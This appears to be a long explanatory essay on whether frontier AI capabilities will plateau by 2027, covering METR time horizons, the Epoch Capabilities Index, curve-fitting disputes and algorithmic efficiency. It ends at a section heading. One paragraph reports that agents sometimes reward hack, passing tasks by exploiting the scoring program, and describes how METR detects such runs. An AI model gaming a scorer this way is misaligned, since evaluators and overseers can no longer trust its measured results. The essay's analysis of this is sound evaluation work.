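# Whether AI capabilities will plateau, and what rules written for 2025 systems would miss by 2027

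## What counts as improvement and what counts as a plateau

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. Such models hold conversations, write software and answer graduate-level science questions, and with suitable tools they carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. Whether their capabilities will keep rising through the end of 2027 or level off before then is an open question. The answer matters to legislators and AI companies because they designed their 2025 rules for the systems of that year. Those rules will still fit if capabilities level off, but if capabilities keep rising, some of the rules will cover the wrong models or require the wrong precautions.

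Much of the disagreement comes from ambiguous terms. People use "plateau" for at least four events, and "improvement without larger training runs" can mean three things.

### How developers make and use a frontier model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts helped to write, divides AI development into stages. In pre-training, the first and broadest stage, the model learns to predict large amounts of text, images or other data. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training is all later training of the same model. Developers may train it further on chosen examples (fine-tuning), or reward good outputs and penalise bad ones (reinforcement learning).

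Both stages change the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine how it responds. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in both stages, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

Inference is the use of a trained model to produce an output in response to a request. The parameters stay fixed, but the amount of computation can vary a great deal. A model can write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or produce many attempts from which a program picks one. In the same report, a model called s1 did substantially better on competition mathematics and doctoral-level science questions when it had more computation for each answer.

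A scaffold, or harness, is software that gives a model tools, memory and a way to work through many steps. An AI agent is a model that pursues a goal through a scaffold.

### What the scores measure

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a fixed method of scoring, usually as a percentage. It measures performance on those tasks and is only indirect evidence about anything else.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score per model, which the research organisation Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks. Its scale is arbitrary and has no maximum. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a score is meaningful only when compared with another model's. Epoch intends a 10-point step to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. Because the ECI combines different skills, a model's score could rise while one of those skills stayed the same. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities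 Index* (2026) splits the index into fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and older question-and-answer tests.

A time horizon expresses an AI's ability as a length of human work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the time people typically take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, explains on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that the figure measures how difficult a task is, though readers often take it for the time an AI can work alone. METR adds that agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The tasks are self-contained and come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and the human comparison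 is someone new to the project, so an eight-hour horizon does not mean that an AI can do anyone's job for a day.

### How a score can flatten while ability rises

Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* gives the formula that links a model's ability to its expected score on one benchmark:

score = σ(α[C − D])

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope α is larger, and the curve steeper, when the questions are more alike in difficulty. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.2, with difficulties of 130 and 160, and capability rises in steps of 10.

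| Ability | Score on the easy test (D = 130) | Score on the hard test (D = 160) |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 12% | 0% |
| 130 | 50% | 0.2% |
| 140 | 88% | 2% |
| 150 | 98% | 12% |
| 160 | 99.8% | 50% |

Scores on the easy test rose by 38 points, then 38, then 10, then less than 2. The largest gain on the hard test came in that last step, so someone who followed only the easy test would wrongly conclude that progress had stopped.

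Real models show the same pattern. In Epoch AI's data, OpenAI's o3 scored 84% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition-style mathematics problems, and its successor GPT-5 scored 91%. On FrontierMath, a much harder set, o3 scored 10% and GPT-5 scored 27%. Both models were run at high reasoning effort.

*Large language models are not improving exponentially*, an essay on popular charts of AI progress, makes a common sceptical argument. It correctly objects that an exponential curve fitted to percentage scores must soon pass 100%, which is impossible. It also takes the S-shape of the scores as evidence that improvement is slowing, but this does not follow, because ability that rises at a steady rate also produces an S-shaped score. The flat top of the curve does not show that ability is still rising, either. Once scores are close to 100%, only harder tasks can show whether improvement has slowed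 or continued.

Time horizons have no 100% mark, but the supply of long tasks limits them in a similar way. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that METR needs some tasks that a model can do and some that it cannot. Once a model solves some of the hardest tasks, the upper bound on its ability becomes very uncertain. In May 2026, METR began marking measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with the tasks it had at the time. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's November 2026 update added much longer and more open-ended tasks.

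### Four events that people call a plateau

The mildest kind of plateau is saturation, which is a limit of the test. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes it as scores so high that a test can no longer distinguish between models. This can happen well short of 100% if some of the questions are faulty, and the Index cites a review that found invalid questions in each of nine widely used benchmarks.

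People also speak of a plateau when one input yields less than it used to. They usually point to pre-training scale, where a developer uses several times more compute to train a larger model and gets a smaller gain than before. Even if this is happening, models can keep improving by other means. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 does better on a range of benchmarks.

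Slower growth is different from a plateau. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, forecasts that progress on METR's time-horizon measure will return to its slower, pre-2024 pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute spending. Capabilities would still be rising if that happened.

A plateau could also be a general stop in progress. The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (2026) distinguishes this from slower growth, with separate scenarios for progress that stalls, slows, continues and accelerates. In the stalled scenario, as The Northlines summarises it, the most advanced systems remain largely unchanged while people keep finding new applications for them. New products and wider use therefore would not rule out a plateau. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* has scenarios for slowed, continued and rapidly accelerated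 progress, but no separate category for a stop.

Only the general stop, in which capability growth falls to near zero across many kinds of task and stays there, is a plateau in the strict sense. Some authors instead use the word for the level that AI reaches. In the "Plateau" scenario of CFG's *Advanced AI possible futures*, for example, AI settles into useful but narrow applications without achieving general intelligence. That kind of forecast could be right even if capabilities were still rising slowly in 2027.

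### A question with a date

"Will AI plateau?" has no answer until someone fixes the measures, the comparison rate and the period. A workable version compares the best models at the end of 2027 with the best models at the end of 2026:

- If they are ahead by about as much as the average yearly gain since 2024, or by more, growth has continued.
- If they are clearly ahead, but by much less than that, growth has slowed.
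- If they are no better, within the error of measurement, on nearly every measure that still has room to rise, capabilities have plateaued.

A full year is the shortest sensible period for judging a plateau, because new models arrive at irregular intervals and a few flat months could be a gap between releases. A plateau that began in the autumn of 2027 therefore could not be identified by the deadline. The three outcomes also leave a wide range between rapid growth and no growth, so someone who expects a sharp slowdown should not predict a plateau.

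The ECI is one suitable measure if both years' scores come from the same edition of the index, since Epoch AI refits the whole scale as new results arrive. Time horizons are another, if the tasks are long enough. We learn little from either about work that a computer cannot grade. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that what AI accomplishes inside companies falls far short of what the benchmark charts imply. A fair test therefore needs at least one measure of open-ended or real work. If benchmarks rose through 2027 and that measure did not, progress would have become narrower, which is neither a plateau nor the growth that most forecasts describe.

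The verdict also depends on whether public or internal models are counted. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) evaluates public models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines one company from the inside, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the models behind the acceleration it describes are unreleased. Public models are the better basis for a verdict because outsiders can test them. Internal models are hard to include, in part because companies can withhold evidence, as Anthropic did when it redacted most of what METR found most informative. But if companies held back their best models, public results could plateau while internal capabilities kept improving.

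### Three readings of "without larger training runs"

One argument against a plateau is that capabilities can rise even if training runs stop growing. Its strength depends on exactly what stops.

Under the loosest reading, capped runs, no single training run gets bigger but companies keep adding chips. Most of AI companies' compute spending goes to research and development, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so a cap on the size of one run would leave most of their computation free to grow. They could run more experiments, train more models of the same size and spend more on inference.

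When total compute is frozen, developers can still get more from each operation by finding better algorithms and data. But every extra experiment or longer chain of reasoning takes computation away from training or serving customers, unless efficiency gains offset the extra use.

If the model is frozen, nobody changes its parameters, so there is no further training, including fine-tuning. Improvement can then come only from more inference compute and a better scaffold. Under this reading, the supply of chips for inference may still grow.

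| Source of improvement | Capped runs | Frozen compute | Frozen model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New models from better algorithms or data | Yes | Yes, but experiments compete for compute | No |
| More post-training | Yes, within the cap | Only at the expense of other uses | No |
| More inference compute per task | Yes | Only at the expense of other uses | Yes |
| Better scaffolds | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI systems that speed up research | Yes | Yes, as far as compute for experiments allows | Only for scaffolds and methods of inference |

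Distillation, in which a model learns from the outputs of a stronger one, is not in the table. It makes existing abilities cheaper and available to more developers, but it cannot directly advance the frontier because it needs a stronger model to copy.

Evidence about one reading of "plateau" is easily mistaken for evidence about another. The Indian Express quotes METR as confident that faster scaling of training compute did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic. But training compute may still have grown at its earlier pace, so the finding does not show what would happen if training runs were capped, still less if compute were frozen.

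There is also a dispute about what counts as improvement. *Large language models are not improving exponentially* suggests that longer time horizons might partly reflect longer runs, so that some of the gain comes from a larger budget rather than better use of it. This is a serious objection for a scientist who wants to know whether models are getting better at reasoning, and comparing models at equal cost would address it. It matters less to a regulator, because a system that can do something dangerous only on a large budget can still do it for anyone who has the money.

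### What it means to calibrate a rule to a capability level

Drafters calibrate a rule to a capability level when they choose its scope and duties to suit systems that can do some things but not others. They may never state that level. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which rests on evidence published before December 2025, lists carrying out multi-day projects independently among the things most experts agreed AI could not do. A legislator working from that list could reasonably write detailed duties for a chatbot and none for an agent that works unattended for a week. The omission would do no harm as long as the list stayed accurate.

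The scope of a rule can be miscalibrated. Legislators cannot easily quantify "dangerous ability" in a statute, so some laws use training compute as a stand-in. If better algorithms later produce the same ability with less compute, models that have it will fall below the legal threshold.

A rule can also fail in the duties it imposes. Suppose a developer must test a model once, before release. The test measures the model's performance with the scaffold and inference budget used that day. But the performance of reasoning models depends partly on inference compute, so their effective capabilities can rise after development ends. The test result can then become outdated even though the model itself has not changed.

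The opposite error is also possible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma": policymakers who act early risk ineffective or even harmful measures, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. A rule written in 2025 for the systems that forecasters expected in 2027 would impose needless costs if capabilities stalled. A rule written for the systems of 2025 depends on capabilities stalling, whether or not its drafters intended that.

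## How fast measured capability is rising and whether the curve is bending

Researchers most often track frontier progress with METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best models kept improving on both between early 2025 and late 2026, and neither measure shows a slowdown. The remaining disputes are over whether a slowdown would be visible yet and whether progress on test tasks carries over to real work.

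### How METR computes a time horizon

METR begins by timing people. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average, and asks them to do each task as fast as they can. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses expert estimates or the times from quality checks. METR then has an AI agent attempt each task six times and fits a logistic curve to the results. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, write the curve as:

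p = σ(β[ln h − ln t])

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, p is the agent's chance of success, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half. The 80% horizon, the task length at which p is 0.8, is h × 4^(−1/β).

The two horizons can be far apart. On METR's original tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those figures imply a shallow curve, with a β of about 0.6, on which the model would succeed at 43% of eight-hour tasks and 28% of 24-hour tasks. When success falls this slowly, a small error in the success rates changes the estimated horizon a lot. The upper limit of METR's estimate for Opus 4.5 was more than 20 hours, which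 METR attributed to noise from limited data.

Cheating has a similarly large effect. An agent sometimes passes by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. METR searches for such runs with language models, keywords and manual checks, and human reviewers then decide whether to change the score. Suppose cheating raised Opus 4.5's apparent success rate on eight-hour tasks from 43% to 53%, with a matching shift at other lengths. Counting those runs as successes would double its horizon, from just under five hours to almost ten. Counting them as failures can understate the horizon, because an agent that cheated might have been able to do the task honestly. If newer models cheat more often, how these runs are scored also affects the measured growth rate.

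### The series up to November 2026

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Released March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | Released December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | Released August 2025 | About 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Released February 2026 | 12 hours (interval: 5 to 66 hours) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Measured by May 2026 | About 16 hours, the limit of the tasks |
| GPT-6 Astra | Released September 2026 | About a working week |

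Lee gives the figures up to Opus 4.6. Marcus gives the figure for Mythos Preview in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, and Faisal (2026) gives the one for GPT-6 Astra in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information.

METR originally found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown 3.3-fold a year. According to Faisal, the update that Kinniment and colleagues published for METR on 20 November 2026 puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year.

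These figures do not all come from the same tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes on the old set and is about three hours in Lee's list. METR attributes such changes mainly to the different tasks and to random variation between runs. In March 2026 it also corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its estimates. The estimates also depend on the choice of statistical model. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) fits new models to METR's public data and proposes different values.

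The individual estimates are also imprecise. METR's David Rein, whom Lee quotes, wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon doubled 3.7 times in the 13 months between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, or once every 3.5 months. If GPT-5's true horizon was twice the measured one and GPT-6 Astra's was half, the doubling time would be about seven and a half months, close to METR's original estimate. Errors that large could explain the acceleration, but they could not explain all of the growth.

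### The capabilities index and Epoch's test for acceleration

The ECI has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI's internal version, which includes its own tests, has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports both figures and cautions that they rest on different benchmarks. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's internal index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

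A steady rise on the ECI is compatible with exponential growth in time horizons. Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon among the models METR has measured. By that rule, a rise of 14 points a year means the horizon doubles every 4.3 months. The two measures therefore show roughly the same pace, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because both rely heavily on tasks whose answers a program can check.

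Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress had sped up. It used four measures:

- the ECI
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- an index built from several mathematics benchmarks
- an index built from WeirdML V2, in which models get five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools

Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. A flexible curve can match past data closely and still forecast badly, so Epoch judged the curves on data it had held back. It fitted each curve to the early models, measured the curve's error on later ones, added one more observation and repeated. Its main score was the average error over the six months after each cut-off.

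Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, predicted these three best. The reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. On the fourth, WeirdML V2, a single straight line fitted best. Epoch suggests this may be because developers have not aimed their recent reinforcement learning at conditions as restricted as WeirdML's. But Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect.

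Epoch could not settle on one growth rate, because several other accelerating curves forecast almost as well as the pair of lines. The pair of lines implies fast but steady progress after the switch to reasoning models, whereas a hyperbola implies ever faster progress. Epoch also notes that the acceleration appeared in mathematics and programming, where automatic checking makes reinforcement learning easy to apply, so progress may not have sped up as much in other kinds of work.

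The study is also better at detecting acceleration than an approaching plateau, because none of its eight candidates levels off at a ceiling. Two of them, the pair of lines and the line with one break, could still have shown a slower pace in the later data.

### A fitted curve that bends in June 2025

Ge and colleagues, three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, took up that possibility in February 2026. They used METR's horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max, and fitted an S-shaped curve:

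horizon = γσ(δ₁ × date + δ₂)

The horizon approaches the ceiling γ. It is exactly half of γ at the curve's inflection point, where growth in hours per month peaks. The best fit put that point at 6 June 2025, which had already passed.

The S-curve's mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. This comparison is biased toward the S-curve, as the paper acknowledges, because the two fits minimised different errors. METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon, so a 20% miss counts equally for an old model and a new one. Ge and colleagues fitted the horizon itself, so a 20% miss on a two-hour horizon counts far more than a 20% miss on a two-minute one. Their curve therefore depends mostly on the eight models released since September 2024. It also has one more parameter than the exponential, and Ge and colleagues tested it only on the data they had used to fit it.

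Ge and colleagues then proposed a mechanistic model in which a system's ability is the product of base ability, which comes from scale and data, and a boost from reasoning training. Each follows its own S-curve. In this fit, base ability passed its inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning was due to pass its own on 6 June 2026. They also prove that the product of several S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points grows exponentially at first, then at a falling percentage rate, and levels off after the last component has passed its inflection point. Further growth would then require a new breakthrough.

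This account fits Epoch's finding that progress accelerated when reasoning models arrived. Both groups think reasoning models caused the acceleration, but Ge and colleagues argue that the faster pace was temporary.

Later measurements went well above their simple curve. GPT-5 came out two months after the supposed inflection, when the curve should have passed half of its ceiling. Its horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes on the tasks they used, so a curve running close to that value must level off at no more than about four and a half hours. METR measured Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes in December 2025, although the uncertainty was large. For Opus 4.6, even the lower end of the interval, five hours, is above the ceiling. The newer tasks give somewhat longer horizons, and adjusting for this would raise the ceiling to about six hours, but Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra are far above that.

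The two-part model did no better. Its forecast roughly matched METR's exponential trend, with a seven-month doubling time, until early July 2026 and then flattened. Extrapolating from GPT-5 at that rate gives a time horizon of about seven hours by July. METR had already measured about 16 hours for Mythos Preview in May, so progress had exceeded both forecasts before they were due to diverge.

These results count against the fitted curves more than against the idea behind them. Ge and colleagues wrote that they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own. They called continued exponential growth plausible and asked for a comparison once more data existed. The 2026 data fit the exponential better, but they do not show whether progress depends on a new breakthrough every few years.

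### Why an early curve does not reveal its ceiling

METR says it doesn't fit S-curves to its series because the left side of a logistic curve looks like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data can produce very different estimated ceilings. For example, we can compare two possible ceilings with no ceiling for a horizon that starts at about one hour and doubles every four months.

| Months | Ceiling of 64 hours | Ceiling of 1,024 hours | No ceiling |
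|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 hours | 1.0 hours | 1 hour |
| 12 | 7.1 hours | 7.9 hours | 8 hours |
| 24 | 32 hours | 60 hours | 64 hours |
| 36 | 57 hours | 341 hours | 512 hours |

After a year, the three columns differ by at most 11%. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, a factor of 13, so measurements that imprecise could not be used to distinguish the columns. The curve with the lower ceiling becomes obviously different from the others only around month 24, when it reaches its inflection point.

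The same reasoning applies in late 2026. Suppose that time horizons have a ceiling of 320 hours, or eight working weeks. A model with a horizon of one working week would then be only an eighth below the pure exponential, too small a difference to see. If the underlying doubling time were 3.6 months, the curve would reach its inflection point about ten months later, in the autumn of 2027. The straight line on METR's logarithmic chart is therefore good evidence against a ceiling at the late-2026 level, but almost none against one a few doublings higher. Evidence for or against that higher ceiling has to come from the causes of progress.

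### Test tasks and real work

Critics of METR's chart object more to the tasks than to the curve. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are contrived and that METR timed a small, biased sample of people. METR itself lists several ways its tasks are easier than real work. A program can score all of them, none involves dealing with other agents, few require careful use of a scarce resource, and few penalize mistakes. Marcus adds that 50% success is a low bar. He notes that METR's charts for 80% success have the same general shape but much lower values, and that they can still measure progress after the 50% chart has run out of hard tasks.

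Some of these flaws would affect the level of the chart but not its slope. If METR's contractors took twice as long as they should have on every task, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would be unchanged. The slope would be wrong if the percentage error grew with task length. This is plausible, since being new to a large project may slow someone down proportionally more than being new to a ten-minute job.

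Data from inside AI companies offer a more direct check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 18 November 2026, estimates how often the company's agents complete real research tasks without human help. Google DeepMind published a similar chart, covering only one period, when it released its Gemini Argon model. From these charts, Naam calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI. His OpenAI figure allows for faulty tools and for ambiguous or impossible requests. Horizons estimated from ECI scores are 41 times longer than the Google figure and 33 times longer than the OpenAI one.

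Part of this difference arises because METR times newcomers to a project. Naam cites an estimate that an expert who knows the project may be up to ten times faster. Even if the full factor of ten applied, real work would still trail the test-based estimates by a factor of three or four. Converting ECI scores into horizons may also introduce some error. Still, Naam has good evidence that METR's hours should not be read as hours of an experienced employee's work.

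### The gap in level and the gap in growth

If the horizons for tests and real research work grew equally fast, the gap between them would be a constant delay. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at 3.6 months per doubling, the horizon for real research work would reach any given level about 18 months after the test-based horizon did. But Naam also claims that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend predicts. If that continued, the delay would keep getting longer.

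OpenAI's success rates over a slightly longer period look more encouraging. The lower two rows of this table come from applying METR's formula to the upper two, assuming typical task lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours for the two groups.

| OpenAI's internal research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
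| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The implied 50% horizon doubled about every five months, only somewhat slower than METR's trend. The implied 80% horizon grew by less than a third in seven months, and its October value is close to Naam's. Rapid growth and near-stagnation can both be fair descriptions of the same agents, because they improved a great deal on long tasks they used to fail but remained unreliable on short ones.

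This calculation is rough because it fits a curve to only two success rates, which leaves no data to check the fit, and because the 80% point is far outside the range of two to eight hours. An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to failures unrelated to task length. If broken tools or missing information made 15% of requests impossible, an agent would have to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Naam tries to correct for this and reports that uncertainty about the correction barely changes his conclusions.

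A stalled 80% horizon can also start rising again. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was 27 minutes, about the same as that of older models, according to The Decoder, although its 50% horizon set a record. A few months later, Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was four hours in Naam's version of METR's chart. The change of task set may account for some of that jump, but the jump is still a reason not to extrapolate from OpenAI's figures between June and October alone.

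OpenAI warned that part of the rise in its agents' success rates may come from changes in which tasks researchers choose to give them, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Researchers who learn what agents do well will give them more of that work, which raises the success rate without any gain in ability. They may also hand over harder tasks, which lowers it. METR avoids this problem by giving each model a fixed set of tasks, but those tasks are less realistic.

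The averages also combine very different results for different kinds of work. TechRadar reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks writing software to run and serve models. Between August and October, they succeeded on 69% of communication tasks and 43% of research infrastructure tasks. An agent that does well on coding tests can evidently still be unreliable at some kinds of programming inside a company.

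METR's November update included tasks that depend on judgment, such as designing new evaluations and scoring philosophical arguments, and Newsroom America reports that models did worse than humans on them. The outlet links this to training, because reinforcement learning is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more open-ended tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

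These results show a gap in level, but METR would need to repeat the tests on later models to measure a growth rate. The evaluation-design task in its present form is poorly suited to that because staff judged none of the designs useful, so a later model could produce much better ones and still score zero.

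## How the same training compute buys more capability

One cause of the rise in capabilities is that developers keep finding ways to get the same result from less training compute.

### Measuring the saving

Algorithmic efficiency is how little training compute a developer needs to reach a fixed level of performance. The gain from an old method to a new one is a ratio:

gain = C_old(L) / C_new(L)

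Here L is the fixed level, which can be a benchmark score or a loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen). If the old method needs 10²⁵ FLOP to reach L and the new one needs 2 × 10²⁴, the gain is fivefold.

Researchers can rarely afford to rerun old methods at full size, so they fit a scaling law to smaller or earlier runs. A simple one is:

loss = floor + k × C^(−b)

Researchers model a training method's loss as a floor plus k/Cᵇ, where the floor is the unpredictability that would remain even for a perfect predictor, k is a constant, C is compute, and b sets how fast extra compute reduces the rest of the loss. To estimate a new method's gain, they extend the old method's curve until it matches the new method's loss, then compare the compute each needs. Suppose b is 0.05 and, at equal compute, the new method's loss above the floor is 5% lower. The old method would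 need (1/0.95)²⁰, or about 2.8 times, as much compute to catch up. It would need 3.6 times as much if b were 0.04, and 2.4 times if b were 0.06. Small errors in the fitted curve therefore cause large errors in the estimated gain.

Effective compute combines the gain with the size of the run:

effective compute = physical compute × g^t

In this formula, g is the yearly gain in efficiency and t is the number of years since a reference date. The table applies the formula over two years, with the compute per training run held at 10²⁶ FLOP.

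| Yearly gain g | Effective compute after two years | Compute then needed for the original result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 6 | 3.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 16 | 2.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP |
| 60 | 3.6 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 2.8 × 10²² FLOP |

All four values of g come from published estimates, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

### Where the savings come from

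Some gains come from architecture, the arrangement of calculations inside the model. A mixture-of-experts model, for example, saves operations by using only some of its parameters for each token (a word or piece of a word). Developers also filter out repetitive or low-quality text and add synthetic data generated by other models. Better optimisers, the procedures that adjust the parameters during training, reach the same loss in fewer steps.

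The NanoGPT speedrun illustrates several of these. In this public contest, which began in May 2024, entrants train a small model to a fixed loss as fast as they can on eight chips. The first run took 45 minutes, and a year later the record was about three minutes. A new optimiser called Muon and a more modern architecture brought large early gains, while later changes saved less time. This 15-fold improvement is a poor guide to the frontier because the contest started from an old design, and some entrants made the chips run faster without reducing the number of operations.

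In distillation, a "student" model learns to reproduce the written answers of a stronger "teacher" model, or the probabilities that the teacher gives to each possible next token. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter student on answers from its much larger R1 model. The student solved 72.6% of the problems in a mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1 and 47% for another 32-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning instead of R1's answers.

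A company can still use a teacher model to advance the frontier indirectly, by having its best model write many answers, keeping only those that pass a check, and training the next model on them. The next model learns from answers that are better than the teacher's average. But training the teacher and generating its answers also took compute, which a count of the next model's training operations may leave out.

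### Why estimates run from threefold to 60-fold

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024) is the usual source for the historical rate. It estimates that newer methods halved the compute needed to reach a given loss about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a 2.8-fold gain each year. The estimate is based on more than 200 language model test results, fitted with a scaling law that includes the date to separate the effect of newer methods from that of larger models and more data. The interval for the halving time runs from 2 to 22 months, which corresponds to yearly gains of 64-fold to 1.5-fold.

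Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) used benchmark scores instead of loss to place models on a common capability scale, the approach behind the ECI. It estimated a gain of about sixfold a year, again with a very wide interval. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) estimated 16-fold to 60-fold a year in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites the full range, threefold to 60-fold, and concludes that any legal limit on training compute would have to fall over time.

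These estimates differ partly because some are based on loss, which reflects only pre-training, while others are based on benchmark scores, which also rise when developers improve post-training. Estimates based on scores therefore count better post-training as a reduction in the training compute needed.

The starting point matters even more for Scher's estimate. He measured catch-up progress, which is how quickly later developers reach a given capability level with less compute. A commenter on his post objected that two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, drive the result, since their developers are widely thought to have used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. If a developer uses ten times as much compute as the best methods of the day require, and methods improve threefold over the next year, an efficient rival that reaches the same level at the end of that year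 will appear to have made a 30-fold gain.

A rate of 60-fold a year also cannot have held for long. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. After three years and eight months of gains at that rate, a developer could train an equally good model with about 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which a single modern AI chip can perform in a few hours. Nobody has come close to that. At threefold a year, a developer would need about 4 × 10²³ FLOP, which is in the range used to train small models.

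Catch-up figures still help predict how soon many developers will be able to build something that only one can build now. They are much less useful for predicting how far the best developer can advance, because a technique that reduces the compute needed to reach an existing capability level, such as distillation, may not do the same for a higher level.

### Small models that overtake large ones

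Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher who used to lead Cohere's research lab, argues in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025) that the link between a model's size and its performance is weakening. She points to small models that outperform much larger ones from a year or so earlier. For example, she counts Llama 3 8B (April 2024) as better than Falcon 180B (September 2023), which has more than 20 times as many parameters.

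Llama 3 8B is about 22 times smaller than Falcon 180B, but its training used about a fifth of the compute because it learned from more data. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for every token. Falcon 180B learned from 3.5 trillion tokens and Llama 3 8B from about 15 trillion, so the two runs took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ and 7 × 10²³ FLOP. That is still a large reduction for seven months, though Falcon may have been an inefficient starting point, like Grok 3 in Scher's data.

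Hooker's examples are good evidence that a large training run gives no lasting lead, but weaker evidence that scale no longer helps, because developers can apply the same improvements to large models. Meta trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 alongside the small one, and the larger model was considerably better.

### What larger runs contributed

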